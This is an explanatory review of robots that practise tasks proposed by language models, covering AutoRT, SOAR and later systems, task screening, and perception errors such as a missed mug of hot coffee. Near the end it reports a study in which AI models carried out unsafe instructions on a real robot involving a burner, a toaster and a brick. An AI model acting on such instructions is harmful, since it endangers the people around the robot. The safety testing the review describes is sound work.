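# Robots that choose their own practice tasks: language-model task proposal and self-generated curricula for robot data collection

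## What it means for a robot to choose its own practice tasks

Most robots that handle objects learn from recordings. Engineers record an arm wiping a counter or putting a cup on a shelf, and use the recordings to train a policy, the program or neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements. Each recorded attempt at one task is an episode. For most of the field's history, a person chose the task for each episode from a list.

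Since about 2023, some research groups have used a foundation model to choose a robot's practice tasks. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many purposes. It may be a language model, which handles text, or a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The model receives an image or a description of the scene, suggests a task for the robot to try, and suggests another after the attempt. The robot's curriculum is the order in which it practises these self-proposed tasks, together with the rule that sets the order.

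### Why robots are short of data

Language models learn from text that people had already written for their own purposes. Robots have no comparable supply, because their training data must pair video with the motor commands that produced the motion. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model. People usually record robot data by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot remotely, and the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) generously estimated that all public robot recordings total roughly 20,000 hours, or a little over two years.

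At least one company, Generalist AI, thinks this worry is out of date. According to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, its models train on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, and robotics is "no longer limited by data". In April 2026, The Robot Report put the figure for the company's next model at half a million hours. That is about 57 years, so Goldberg's gap is still well over a thousandfold. But his comparison assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, which nobody has established.

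Teleoperation is slow because it needs a trained operator for the whole session. It also needs a robot, a control rig and a staged scene, so output grows only as fast as the budget for machines and wages. In the cost model of *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), a session takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. Collecting the 350 hours in DROID, a public dataset, took 50 people twelve months.

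More demonstrations of the same task, in the same place and with the same object, also stop helping much after a point. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) collected over 40,000 human demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the resulting policies in places and on objects absent from the training data. According to the summary in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of place and object. Policies trained on demonstrations from 32 places, with one object in each, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. The study varied the surroundings while keeping the task fixed (pouring water, for instance), so it is direct evidence for varying places and objects but only indirect evidence for varying tasks.

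Teleoperators could supply that variety, but they mostly work through scripts in prepared rooms. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that AgiBot World, one of the largest public collections, used 100 robots in a purpose-built facility of 4,000 square metres. Its 2,976 hours cover 217 tasks. Ma and colleagues found that robot recordings repeat a small set of actions and objects. They also trained the same model separately on 5,000 hours of robot data and on 5,000 hours of first-person video of people at everyday activities. Performance on unfamiliar tasks stopped improving much earlier with the robot data. This suggests that video of people could supply the variety instead, and filming people costs far less than running robots. Their recipe still ends with training on a smaller amount of robot data.

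A robot can also run a fixed program all night with no operator, but the data it records has little variety. Most industrial robots weld or paint in nearly identical motions, and Goldberg notes that factories save little of the data. His own company, Ambi Robotics, has gathered 22 years' worth of data from machines that sort parcels. The parcels differ, but the task and surroundings hardly change. Having robots propose their own tasks is an attempt to collect more varied data while keeping the low labour cost of a fixed program.

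### One turn of the loop

Suppose a robot with one arm is at a table with a sponge, a bowl and a kitchen knife. A vision-language model lists the three objects from a camera image. The proposer, the model that suggests what the robot should try next, returns four tasks: put the sponge in the bowl, push the bowl to the left, slice the sponge with the knife, and hold the bowl up and wipe underneath it. Before the robot moves, a screening step checks each task for feasibility and safety. It rejects the slicing because it involves a blade and the wiping because it needs two arms.

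Two tasks remain, and a rule must choose between them. If the robot has pushed the bowl forty times and has never put anything in it, a rule that favours neglected tasks will select the sponge task. The instruction then goes to the policy, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a vision-language model and outputs robot actions from images and an instruction. The gripper picks up the sponge but hits the rim of the bowl, and the sponge lands on the far side of the table. A success detector, the model or program that determines whether an attempt achieved its task, checks the final image against the instruction and records a failure.

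The sponge is now somewhere new, but nobody has to put it back. Returning the scene to a state from which practice can continue is called a reset, and self-proposed tasks are appealing partly because they require fewer resets. The system takes another image, and the proposer suggests a task that fits the new scene. After hundreds or thousands of these rounds, engineers train the policy on what the robot recorded, often using only the attempts that the detector marked as successes. They then load the updated policy onto the robot, and collection can start again.

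Errors at each step carry over to the next. If the vision-language model mistakes the sponge for a block of cheese, the proposed tasks will involve cheese, and if the detector marks failed attempts as successes, the policy will train on them as good examples.

A robot can practice unattended without choosing its own tasks. RoboCat, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, improved from its own attempts, but people had picked the tasks and supplied 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of each, according to *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024). In an intermediate case, people write a list of tasks and the model chooses from it.

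### Curiosity, goals and Minecraft

The idea is older than language models and comes from developmental robotics, which studies how robots might learn the way young children do. Children explore objects and practise near the edge of their ability long before anyone sets them a task, and researchers looked for quantities that would lead a robot to do the same. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists several: the error in the robot's own predictions, novelty, intermediate difficulty, and learning progress, which is how quickly the robot is improving at something. A robot that seeks only prediction error can get stuck on noise that it will never learn to predict. Seeking learning progress helps avoid this, because the robot's predictions of noise don't improve.

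A related method, goal babbling, has the robot choose outcomes to reach, such as a hand position, instead of issuing random motor commands and observing the results, as earlier methods did. All of these systems drew their goals from a space that designers had fixed in advance, so a robot whose goals were hand positions could not set itself the goal of emptying a drawer.

Describing goals in language gave agents a much larger set to choose from. ELLM, a method that Yuqing Du and colleagues published in 2023, gave a language model a text description of an agent's current situation, asked it for suitable goals, and rewarded the agent for reaching them. The agents acted in a survival game and a simulated household. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released the same year, played Minecraft. Its language model proposed each new task based on the player's inventory, surroundings and past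 successes and failures, which its developers called an automatic curriculum. The model then wrote code to carry out the task and stored working programs in a library for reuse.

Minecraft is easier to work in than a real kitchen because the software can read exactly what the player holds and nothing breaks permanently. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes Voyager as the system most similar to its own, and identifies reliability and safety as problems that Voyager largely avoided by running in simulation.

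### AutoRT and SOAR

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, ran for seven months in four office buildings, with their kitchens and cafeterias. The robots were mostly wheeled machines with one arm and a camera, and each supervisor watched three to five of them. Ahn and colleagues count 53 robots in all, with more than 20 at work at the peak (Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) says 52). Together they collected about 77,000 episodes under more than 6,650 unique instructions, though two wordings of one errand count as two instructions. A vision-language model described the scene, a language model proposed tasks, and a second call to a language model either rejected each task or assigned it to one of three ways of carrying it out. Those were teleoperation, a scripted picking routine, and RT-2, an early VLA. The system then drew one of the surviving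 tasks at random. The split between the three is easy to overlook:

| How the robot carried out the task | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

The language model supplied the tasks, and a fixed routine did nearly all of the moving. The team ran RT-2 less often because it failed so much in these unfamiliar rooms. AutoRT only collected data. It scored episodes for variety but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it had no automatic success detector and no built-in retraining cycle.

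SOAR (Scaled Collection for Autonomous Improvement), published in July 2024, let robots choose their own practice tasks and judge the results. Zhou and colleagues at UC Berkeley set up five small WidowX arms at separate tables, with plexiglass barriers to keep objects from falling off overnight. Over a few weeks the arms recorded 30,582 episodes with 53 sets of objects. The main experiments, in ten scenes, took about 120 robot hours. CogVLM, a vision-language model, checked which tasks were possible in the current scene, and a selection rule favoured those the robot had tried least. An image-editing model then generated a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later, and the policy tried to make the real scene match. After each attempt, CogVLM judged the last frame, and the team retrained the policy on the attempts it judged successful.

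SOAR had less freedom to choose tasks than AutoRT. When CogVLM had to invent tasks, it might suggest opening a microwave door that the arm could not reach, so people wrote the list of possible tasks in advance. CogVLM only judged which of them made sense at a given moment. SOAR therefore provides much more evidence about judging, ordering and retraining than about inventing tasks, for which AutoRT is the better source.

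### Where such systems stand in late 2026

Both projects relied on models that are now several generations old. Their closest successor on real hardware is probably *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, in which a vision-language model proposed tasks and a VLA attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. SOAR retrained only on successes, but PlayWorld uses its recordings to train a video model that predicts what the cameras will see after a given action, so recordings of dropped or sliding objects are also worth keeping. For the same reason, the vision-language model varies the wording of its tasks to get different behaviour from the VLA.

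Other projects have kept to training policies. *RoboGene* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose tasks for data collection and people verify the feedback that the system stores. Its dataset has 18,000 episodes. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) list smaller efforts in their survey, *Towards Agentic Robots*. Tether, which steers practice towards tasks that still lack successful examples, made 1,946 attempts, and FIND recorded 456 episodes in six hours. AutoRT dates from January 2024 but is still mentioned often, partly because it collected 77,000 episodes, far more than any of these.

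In a newer line of work, a language model writes programs for the robot, and the policy's weights don't change. The clearest example of self-chosen practice here is RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), built by Zhang and colleagues. During play, its agents propose tasks, write and run code for them, diagnose failures, and save what works as functions that later programs can call. RATs is similar to Voyager, but with a robot arm. The play takes place in simulation, and the saved functions have had only preliminary tests on a real robot. Physical practice would take many more resources. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that robot programs are becoming easy to write but trustworthy evidence that they work remains hard to get, because each check takes a simulator run, a training run or time on a robot.

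General-purpose models have also begun to serve as the policy. In their survey, Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, with no task-specific training, averaged 22.48% success on 42 simulated manipulation tasks, against 19.34% for the best trained policy in their comparison. One model could therefore both propose a task and carry it out, though its success rate is still low, and Qin and colleagues also cite its slow responses and running costs as obstacles.

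In their October 2026 survey, *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues found that humans still design most training pipelines, diagnose unfamiliar failures and make the final decision about which updates a robot keeps. They looked for cases in which an independent evaluator had confirmed that a robot had become better at improving itself, and found none.

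## How a model turns a scene into a list of tasks

The language model that proposed AutoRT's tasks received a second model's short description of what was in front of the robot, rather than an image. Its proposals therefore depended partly on where the robot had driven and how the second model described the scene.

### AutoRT, from map to prompt

The team made one map of each collection area and copied it to all the robots there. To build the map, a vision-language model converted every object it detected into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar things, and stored it with the object's position. A robot could then look up a place by meaning, so the query "sponge" would lead it to the object whose embedding was closest to that of the word.

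Ahn and colleagues wanted the robots to favour destinations with easier tasks. They took about 70 object names from earlier projects, such as apple, drawer and sponge, and averaged their embeddings. They then gave each object on the map a score *s* for its similarity to that average, rescaled so that the least similar object scored 0 and the most similar scored 1. The chance of driving to an object was proportional to *s*^β. The team left β at 1, which made a robot three times as likely to drive to an object scoring 0.9 as to one scoring 0.3. Setting β to 2 would have made it nine times as likely. The team never revised or tested the list, which includes "human" and "socket" even though the robots' safety rules put both off limits.

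People also influenced the tasks by changing which objects the robots saw. An office mostly contains office supplies, so a robot there will mostly get office tasks. To add variety, the team gathered over 100 other objects, including plastic toys and soda cans, and scattered a different selection around each day.

Once the robot reached its destination, a vision-language model described the camera image in text and named five objects. In one example these were soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. The task proposer worked only from this text, so it couldn't take into account that a drawer was already open unless the text mentioned it.

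The proposer's prompt began by giving the language model the role of a robot operating in an office. It then listed the robot constitution, a set of written rules about safety and the robot's physical limits, with a slot where a person could add a command. The description and the five objects followed. The team used the language model without extra training for this job.

The rest of the prompt depended on which policy would act. The system drew the policy first, and gave teleoperation less than a third of the draws when one person was watching three robots. It then requested tasks to suit that policy:

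| Policy | What the proposer read | Tasks it could suggest | Number requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Scene description and objects | Complex, creative or dexterous tasks, with no simple pick and place | 10 |
| RT-2 | Scene description and objects | Seven patterns, such as "move x near y", "knock down x" and "open x" | 10 |
| Scripted picking | Objects only | "Pick" followed by an object | 3 |

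The teleoperation prompt produced AutoRT's best-known tasks. Ahn and colleagues' project page shows people steering robots to arrange cups into a circle and fluff the pillows on a couch. But about 95% of AutoRT's episodes were scripted picks. In these, the model only named an object, and the routine then lowered the gripper to it, closed the fingers and lifted.

Roughly 15,400 scripted picks, 2,500 teleoperated episodes and 44 RT-2 episodes succeeded. Teleoperation therefore accounted for 4% of all episodes but 14% of the successes. AutoRT's large total is good evidence that a robot can find and attempt to pick up many different things in many places. The evidence for open-ended task proposal on real hardware is much weaker, and comes mainly from about 3,000 episodes in which a person controlled the robot.

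### What the model adds to a template

Ahn and colleagues also tested the task proposer separately, before any screening. They placed a robot in front of five scenes and collected 75 tasks from each of three generators. The first was a template that paired a random verb from a fixed list with an object the vision-language model had detected, much as the RT-1 project had produced its instructions. The second was AutoRT's language model with a human command, such as "collect gardening tasks" or "how would you clean this mess?", and the third was the same model without a command. A task counted as relevant if it followed the command.

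| Generator | Feasible | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 39 of 75 (52%) | 20 of 75 (27%) |
| Language model, no command | 62 of 75 (83%) | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| Language model with command | 58 of 75 (77%) | 46 of 75 (61%) |

The template often paired words that don't belong together, such as "open glass" and "close electronics". The language model mostly avoided such pairs, but without a command it tended to suggest moving things from one place to another. In the gardening scene, it proposed moving the planter from one side of the table to the other. In the messy scene, it proposed moving a toy from the table to the desk, and also from the desk to the table. With a command, it proposed removing dead leaves from the plant and coiling a cable neatly.

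Feasibility was slightly lower with the command, but the difference is four tasks out of 75 and could easily be chance. The gain in relevance and the language model's advantage over the template in feasibility are both much larger. These results come from only five scenes, so the exact percentages could be quite different in another building.

A task counts as feasible here if it is possible for the robot, even if the robot's policy is bad at it. Picking up a cup is feasible for a one-armed robot, yet the scripted routine failed in most of its episodes. A better proposer can remove infeasible tasks like "open glass", but it can do little about missed grasps.

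### Working from the image

In PlayWorld, the 2026 Princeton system, Yin and colleagues gave the camera image directly to GPT-4, without first turning it into a written description. GPT-4 wrote one short instruction at a time. Their example prompt tells the model to look first for objects outside a taped square on the table. If it finds one, it must write an instruction to move that object back towards the centre. Otherwise it can use any of four sentence patterns: put one thing on another, remove one thing from another, put one thing near another, or pick something up and put it onto something else.

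The model could substitute other verbs and nouns, and some tasks it proposed went well beyond the patterns, such as flipping a block upside down or dragging a towel across the table. Yin and colleagues varied the wording to get varied behaviour from the VLA, but they also wanted instructions it could carry out. The patterns keep most tasks close to commands the VLA handles well.

In SOAR, the model had far less to do because people had already written the tasks. The ten scenes in the main experiments had between two and six tasks each, 36 in all, and every task had an opposite, such as putting the mushroom in the blue bowl and taking it out, opening and closing the drawer, or folding and unfolding the cloth. Completing one task made another possible, so the robot could keep working without a person to rearrange the table.

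Zhou and colleagues had CogVLM check the list against the current scene by answering questions about an image, because open models of the time did well on tests in that format. GPT-4 first turned each task into a yes/no question and specified which answer would make the task possible. For "put the green block into the brown bowl", the question was whether the green block was in the brown bowl, and the task was possible if the answer was no. For moving a crayon from a plate to the table, the question was whether the crayon was on the plate, and the task was possible if the answer was yes.

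CogVLM then received the question and a picture of the table. In the green block example, its answer was that the block was outside the bowl, on the edge of the transparent platform. GPT-4 reduced this to "false", which matched the required answer, so the task went into the set of possible tasks.

The question checks only whether the task still needs doing, not whether the robot can do it. Putting a green block in the bowl would pass even if the block were wedged in a corner beyond the arm's reach, because it isn't in the bowl yet. SOAR relied on people to choose objects and tasks the arm could manage, and on barriers to keep the objects nearby. This worked for small tables with a handful of objects, but in AutoRT's offices someone would have needed to write a new list for every counter and desk.

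### Imagining a new arrangement

A proposer can also describe how the scene should look after the task and leave the actions until later. *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo et al., 2025) presents IVE, a system that works this way, and tests it on a simulated table and a real one. GPT-4o first converts the camera image into a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them. The published prompts allow two relations, "stacked on" and "near".

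Suppose a table holds a red cup, a blue block and a tray. The block is on the tray and the cup is beside it, so the graph contains two relations:

- blue block, stacked on, tray
- red cup, near, tray

The model must keep the same three objects and imagine different relations between them. It might propose this graph:

- red cup, stacked on, tray
- blue block, near, tray

The model then writes a sequence of moves to reach the goal: put the red cup on the tray, then put the blue block to the left of the tray. In that order, the robot would place the cup while the block is still on the tray. A separate checking step can send the plan back and suggest moving the block first.

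The model also receives earlier scene graphs that resemble the current one, and it must propose an arrangement that isn't among them. Graphs make this comparison easy because two photographs of the same arrangement can have identical graphs even though they differ in thousands of pixels.

Even this small vocabulary allows many possible goals. Each pair of objects has four possibilities, since the two can be unrelated, near each other, or stacked in either order. Three objects form three pairs, which allow at most 64 graphs. Five objects form ten pairs, which allow about a million, although many of these are physically impossible.

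But every goal in this space is a rearrangement. The graph can't represent wiping the tray, filling the cup or opening a drawer, so IVE can't propose them. The graph also doesn't distinguish a block to the left of the tray from one to the right, since both count as "near", even though the robot has separate moves for the two. People also supply the object names, and the model may use only those.

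To test whether the model was needed to imagine goals, Lee and colleagues had simple rules generate the target graphs and kept the model for planning the moves. The robot then discovered 27% fewer distinct arrangements. Removing the memory of earlier graphs reduced the number by almost as much, 22%. Most of the variety therefore survived without a model to imagine the goals, which makes sense when a goal is only a new set of relations among known objects. Rules would have a harder time proposing tasks that aren't defined by such relations, such as fluffing a pillow.

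### Goals at three levels

In *ProactiveVLA*, Tian, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave their task proposer a syllabus. Their system, which they have tested only in simulation, uses OpenAI's Codex as the agent that proposes goals and directs the robot. The VLA is one of the agent's tools and doesn't change. The agent writes notes on what it has learned and reads them before later tasks.

The agent first attempts a task that it has been given. It spends the rest of its budget of interactions on its own goals, at three levels:

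1. Object affordances, or what a single object allows. A goal at this level must contain exactly one change that a camera can confirm, such as opening one drawer or lifting one object off its surface.
2. State-changing interactions, which alter the scene in a meaningful way. One example is placing a bowl in a top drawer that is already open and checking that it sits there stably.
3. Compositions of several interactions. The agent might pick up a vegetable, rinse it under the tap, transfer it to a bowl and put the bowl in its final place.

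The agent must complete at least three tasks at the first level, two at the second and one at the third. It can build a third-level task only from skills it has already verified, so if it fails to open the drawer, it cannot build longer tasks that depend on opening it.

Tian and colleagues tested the levels by removing them and letting the agent explore freely with the same budget. They then ran ten trials of each of ten tasks, with the objects in changed positions. Overall success fell from 71% to 42%. The success rate for turning on the stove stayed at 100%, while the rate for opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside fell from 80% to 10%. Skipping the initial task had a much smaller effect, lowering overall success to 68%.

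In the same paper, Harness VLA, the system on which ProactiveVLA builds, scored 66% in this setting. It uses its budget to practise the given task and proposes no tasks of its own. Free exploration did much worse than Harness VLA, and self-proposed tasks with the three levels did slightly better.

The comparison may be unfair to free exploration, because the version without levels still sorted its notes into three categories designed for the three kinds of goal. The ten trials of each task also reuse the same notes, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the agent explored again from scratch. Even so, the 29-point gap is large enough to suggest that a capable model can waste much of a small budget when it chooses its goals freely.

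### Generating the scene as well as the task

A robot in a real kitchen can practise only with the objects already there, while a system working in simulation can choose a task and then create the objects it requires. Ahn and colleagues trace the idea of self-generated instructions to a 2023 paper by Zhou Xian and colleagues, which proposed generating tasks and scenes together for simulated robots. RoboGen and GenSim, two of the best-known systems of this kind, appeared later that year.

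*V-CAGE* (2026) describes an early pipeline in which a language model writes code for the simulated environment, the task specification and an expert policy that can perform the task. Later systems widened the range of scenes. GenSim2 handles multi-step tasks and objects with moving parts. RoboTwin generates varied 3D objects from single photographs and has language-model agents write programs for two-armed robots.

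In *ForeRobo* (2025), the system draws an object at random from a library and asks GPT-4 what a robot could do with it. For a cabinet, GPT-4 might propose putting a book in the drawer. Each proposal includes a description, the moving part involved (here the drawer) and any other objects the task needs (the book). The system then builds the scene and generates the goal state. Because the starting object is random, the model can't keep proposing tasks for the same few objects.

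*GenDexHand* (2025) gives the model more choice. It shows a language model the whole object library and a particular robotic hand, and the model proposes tasks that the hand could do with those objects. The model must then also specify where each object goes and what state it starts in, which would already be set in a real room. A sensible task such as opening a box becomes useless if the box starts open or out of reach.

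RATs, the system that learns through simulated play, also builds scenes for its tasks on one of its benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues show the proposer the current scene, the robot's saved skills and the lessons from its failures. The proposer writes candidate tasks, a scoring rule selects one, and another agent builds an environment for it. *EmbodiedStudio* (2026) writes the scene and the task together, then uses simulator feedback and an independent review to make the result more stable.

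A system can generate scenes without choosing its own tasks. *AXIS* (2026) starts from an instruction such as "pick up the toy car on the table". The system identifies the objects the task needs, adds others as decoration, and arranges them according to a difficulty level. This saves a great deal of labour, but the initial instruction determines what the robot will practise.

### How much freedom each design leaves

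The word "propose" covers very different amounts of choice in these systems:

| System | Fixed in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Every task | Which tasks are possible now |
| AutoRT, scripted picking | The verb "pick" | The object |
| PlayWorld | Four suggested sentence patterns | The objects and the wording |
| IVE | Object names, relations and moves | The target arrangement and the plan |
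| ProactiveVLA | Three levels, with a minimum number of tasks at each | The goals within each level |
| AutoRT, teleoperation | Rules and a request for complex tasks | The whole task |
| *GenDexHand* | A library of objects and a robotic hand | The task and the scene |

SOAR's limits arose because CogVLM couldn't judge what the arm could reach, so they will probably disappear as task-proposing models improve. PlayWorld's limits have more to do with the VLA, which has to understand the instruction and carry it out. A better proposer would still need to choose tasks close to what the policy can do, or hand them to a person, as AutoRT did with its most inventive suggestions. ProactiveVLA used a strong 2026 agent, which still did far better with a syllabus than without one.

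None of these projects tested another system's proposer while keeping everything else the same, so the table doesn't show which proposer is best. For collecting unattended data on a real arm, restricting the proposer is probably still safer, at least until policies can carry out a wider range of tasks. Simulation allows more freedom because a bad proposal wastes only computing time.

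## When the model misreads the scene

A bad proposal can lead a real robot to spill something, break something or injure someone. Some proposals, such as slicing a sponge, are foolish even when the model has described the scene correctly. Others would be sensible if the model's description were accurate, and a screening step that relies on the same description is unlikely to reject them.

### From a wrong description to a bad task

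A model can misread a scene in at least five ways:

| Error | What the model reports | What is really there | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | A sponge beside the sink | A patch of glare | The gripper closes on nothing |
| Missed object or person | A box on a table | A box with someone's hand behind it | The arm pushes the box into the hand |
| Wrong state | An empty mug | A mug of hot coffee | The coffee spills |
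| Wrong physical property | An empty cardboard box | A box full of printer paper | The arm strains or drops the box |
| Wrong reach | A drawer the arm can open | A drawer too far away | The arm stops short |

When the model invents an object or misjudges what the robot can reach, it usually only wastes an attempt. The other errors are more dangerous because the robot can start the task, and may get far into it, before anything goes wrong.

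A better vision model won't fix all of these, because sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer. A sealed box looks the same whether it is empty or full, and a camera level with a mug can't see into it. In such cases, the model can only guess based on what is usually true.

Ahn and colleagues list perception failures that could spread through AutoRT, including hallucinated objects, motion blur and poor performance in unfamiliar places. They also call the written scene description a bottleneck. Foundation models also had trouble with the physics of objects and the abilities of a particular robot, a problem the team set aside for simplicity.

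The out-of-reach microwave door in SOAR shows that the bottleneck isn't the only cause. Zhou and colleagues used CogVLM, a 2023 model that worked directly from the image, so the information wasn't lost in a written description. But a picture of a microwave doesn't show how far the robot's arm extends.

### A mug of coffee in AutoRT

Suppose an AutoRT robot stops at a desk with a mug of hot coffee beside some papers. The vision-language model's output includes the mug, the papers, a stapler, a pen and a napkin, but not the coffee.

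If the system has sampled scripted picking, the proposer receives only these names and suggests "pick mug". This is an ordinary task for AutoRT, whose published examples include "Take the cup off the table".

The task then goes to screening. The published screening prompt contains the robot constitution, a summary of each policy, 14 worked examples and, at the end, the list of proposed tasks. It has no image or scene description. The paper's introduction describes this step as drawing on the robot's observations, but with this prompt the screener can get them only through the wording of the tasks.

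"Pick mug" breaks none of the rules. It doesn't involve a living thing, a sharp object or an electrical one. A mug is lighter than a book, the weight limit, and the robot can lift it with one arm. A general rule forbids injuring people, but nothing in the words "pick mug" suggests an injury. The task therefore goes to the scripted routine, which missed far more often than it succeeded, and a failed grasp could easily tip over a full mug.

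A more careful description might not have helped. If the vision-language model had output "a mug of hot coffee", the proposer could still have shortened this to "pick mug", and the screener would have received only that. Even with the full phrase, the screener might still have accepted the task, because none of the printed rules mentions hot or full objects. One of the worked examples accepts a request to pour a kettle into a plant without checking whether the water is hot.

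The screener can catch an invented object only if the wording reveals it. Another worked example shows "pick up a shadow" being rejected because a shadow isn't a real object, but "pick stapler" would pass whether or not a stapler was there. AutoRT's published proposals also include "Pick up the blue and yellow object". Those words don't show whether the object is heavy, sharp or plugged in.

Ahn and colleagues supplemented the safety prompts with human supervision and physical safeguards. People removed unsafe objects from the area, and at least one person kept every robot in sight unless its workspace was barricaded. Teleoperators checked each task before demonstrating it. The robots paused if the force on their joints passed a limit, and people could stop them with a physical button. These measures make a serious accident much less likely, though removing hazards in advance works better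 for knives than for coffee, which an office worker can put down at any moment.

### How well newer models recognise hazards

The first results on newer models were encouraging. *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), a Google DeepMind report, tested the company's models on ASIMOV, its own set of safety tests for robots. It found that the models had a strong understanding of physical safety, both in pictures and in scenarios from real injury reports.

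A harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time on three kinds of material:

| Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Choose the likeliest injury from four options | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
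| 287 short videos | Recognise a risk of injury and say when to step in | Risk recognition 27 points below text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 below for GPT-5 |
| 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's limits | Point to objects the robot could safely handle | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The written scenarios came from US emergency department reports, and the videos showed similar accidents. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less accuracy on video than the other two leading models. Its estimate of the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

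The gap between text and video fits the coffee example. A model that reads "a child is reaching for a mug of hot coffee" will very probably identify a burn as the danger. Noticing the child, the mug and the coffee in a video is harder. Even with text, the models were worse at judging actions than situations. The top score was 74% for saying whether a given action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, a task close to what a screener does.

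In the image test, a rule might be that each of the robot's arms could lift 10 kg, or that its gripper must not touch anything hot. Even one point placed on a forbidden object counted as a violation. The models had the most trouble with rules about the gripper's shape and type. In one image, they had to choose a safe place to hold an object with a simple clamp, which would let a badly balanced object swing loose. All three leading models chose an unsafe place.

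These violation rates are probably much higher than a robot's would be in an ordinary kitchen. Jindal and colleagues used synthetic images generated to test the rules, and kept only those in which human raters agreed there was a forbidden object. Some violations also occurred even though the model had identified the hazard. In one published example, it correctly described a rope as smoking and glowing, but pointed to it anyway because it had misinterpreted the request as asking for objects that broke the rule.

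Google DeepMind has since released stronger models. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report large gains in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The model halted a humanoid robot when a person came close, and let it resume only once the area was clear. But in the official information sheet, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

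The tests have also moved closer to the decisions a screener makes. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers choices that depend on the robot's reach and payload, as well as choices under uncertainty. It still doesn't cover sudden faults or moving disturbances. No test yet measures the full time a real robot takes to respond after a hazard appears.

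The strongest models are still inconsistent on general tests of vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies missed the correct answer, which is four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

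Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already tripped up at least one model, so a robot's error rate on everyday scenes should be lower. But even a 2% error rate would mean about 1,500 misread scenes over a collection as large as AutoRT's.

Two other studies looked at why models fail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tests of intuitive visual reasoning, and attributed 53% of them to perception. The largest causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that models often relied on what they had learned in training rather than what an image showed. This error accounted for a median of 21.5% of failures across models. That study used scientific images, but the same error could easily lead a robot to treat an unusual mug, kettle or cable as a typical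 one.

Recognising a hazard is also little use if the model goes ahead anyway. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models unsafe instructions for a real two-armed robot. Four of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. On the other three tasks, which involved a burner, a toaster and a brick, no model refused more than 5% of the time. The refusal rates alone don't show whether the models overlooked the danger or recognised it and carried on.

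### Ways to catch a misreading

The most obvious fix for AutoRT is to give the screener the camera image, so that it could detect the coffee even if the first model had left it out. AutoRT used a text-only language model for screening, which made this awkward, but current models routinely accept images.

Using a second model as the screener should also help, but less than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. If one model overlooks a faint wisp of steam, another may well overlook it too. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), by contrast, the six models mostly succeeded on different questions, but the best of them solved only 9 of 85, so there were few successes to compare.

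How the system questions the screener also matters. Jindal and colleagues trained a model to list every object in the image and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. After training on 200 examples, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. A screener could do the same for each object on the desk before approving "pick mug".

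Letting a model reason for longer is less reliable. It reduced violations in ASIMOV-2.0, especially for smaller models, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helped much less with visual questions than with text. This is probably because reasoning helps a model apply a rule to objects it has recognised, but can't recover a detail it missed in the image.

A correct verdict doesn't prove the model understood the scene, either. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) asked models to predict physical events and gave them five smaller tests of the perception and physics involved. Most of the correct predictions came from models that passed only three or four of the five. A screener might therefore approve a safe task for the wrong reasons, and approve an unsafe one that looks similar.

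**Asking again** works if the errors are occasional. A system could ask the model three times and reject the task if any answer mentions a hazard. If the model overlooks the coffee one time in ten and its answers are independent, it would miss it all three times only once in a thousand. The results from Kelly and colleagues offer some support for asking again, because the five best models all scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. However, the system would also wrongly reject more tasks, since a single false alarm would be enough.

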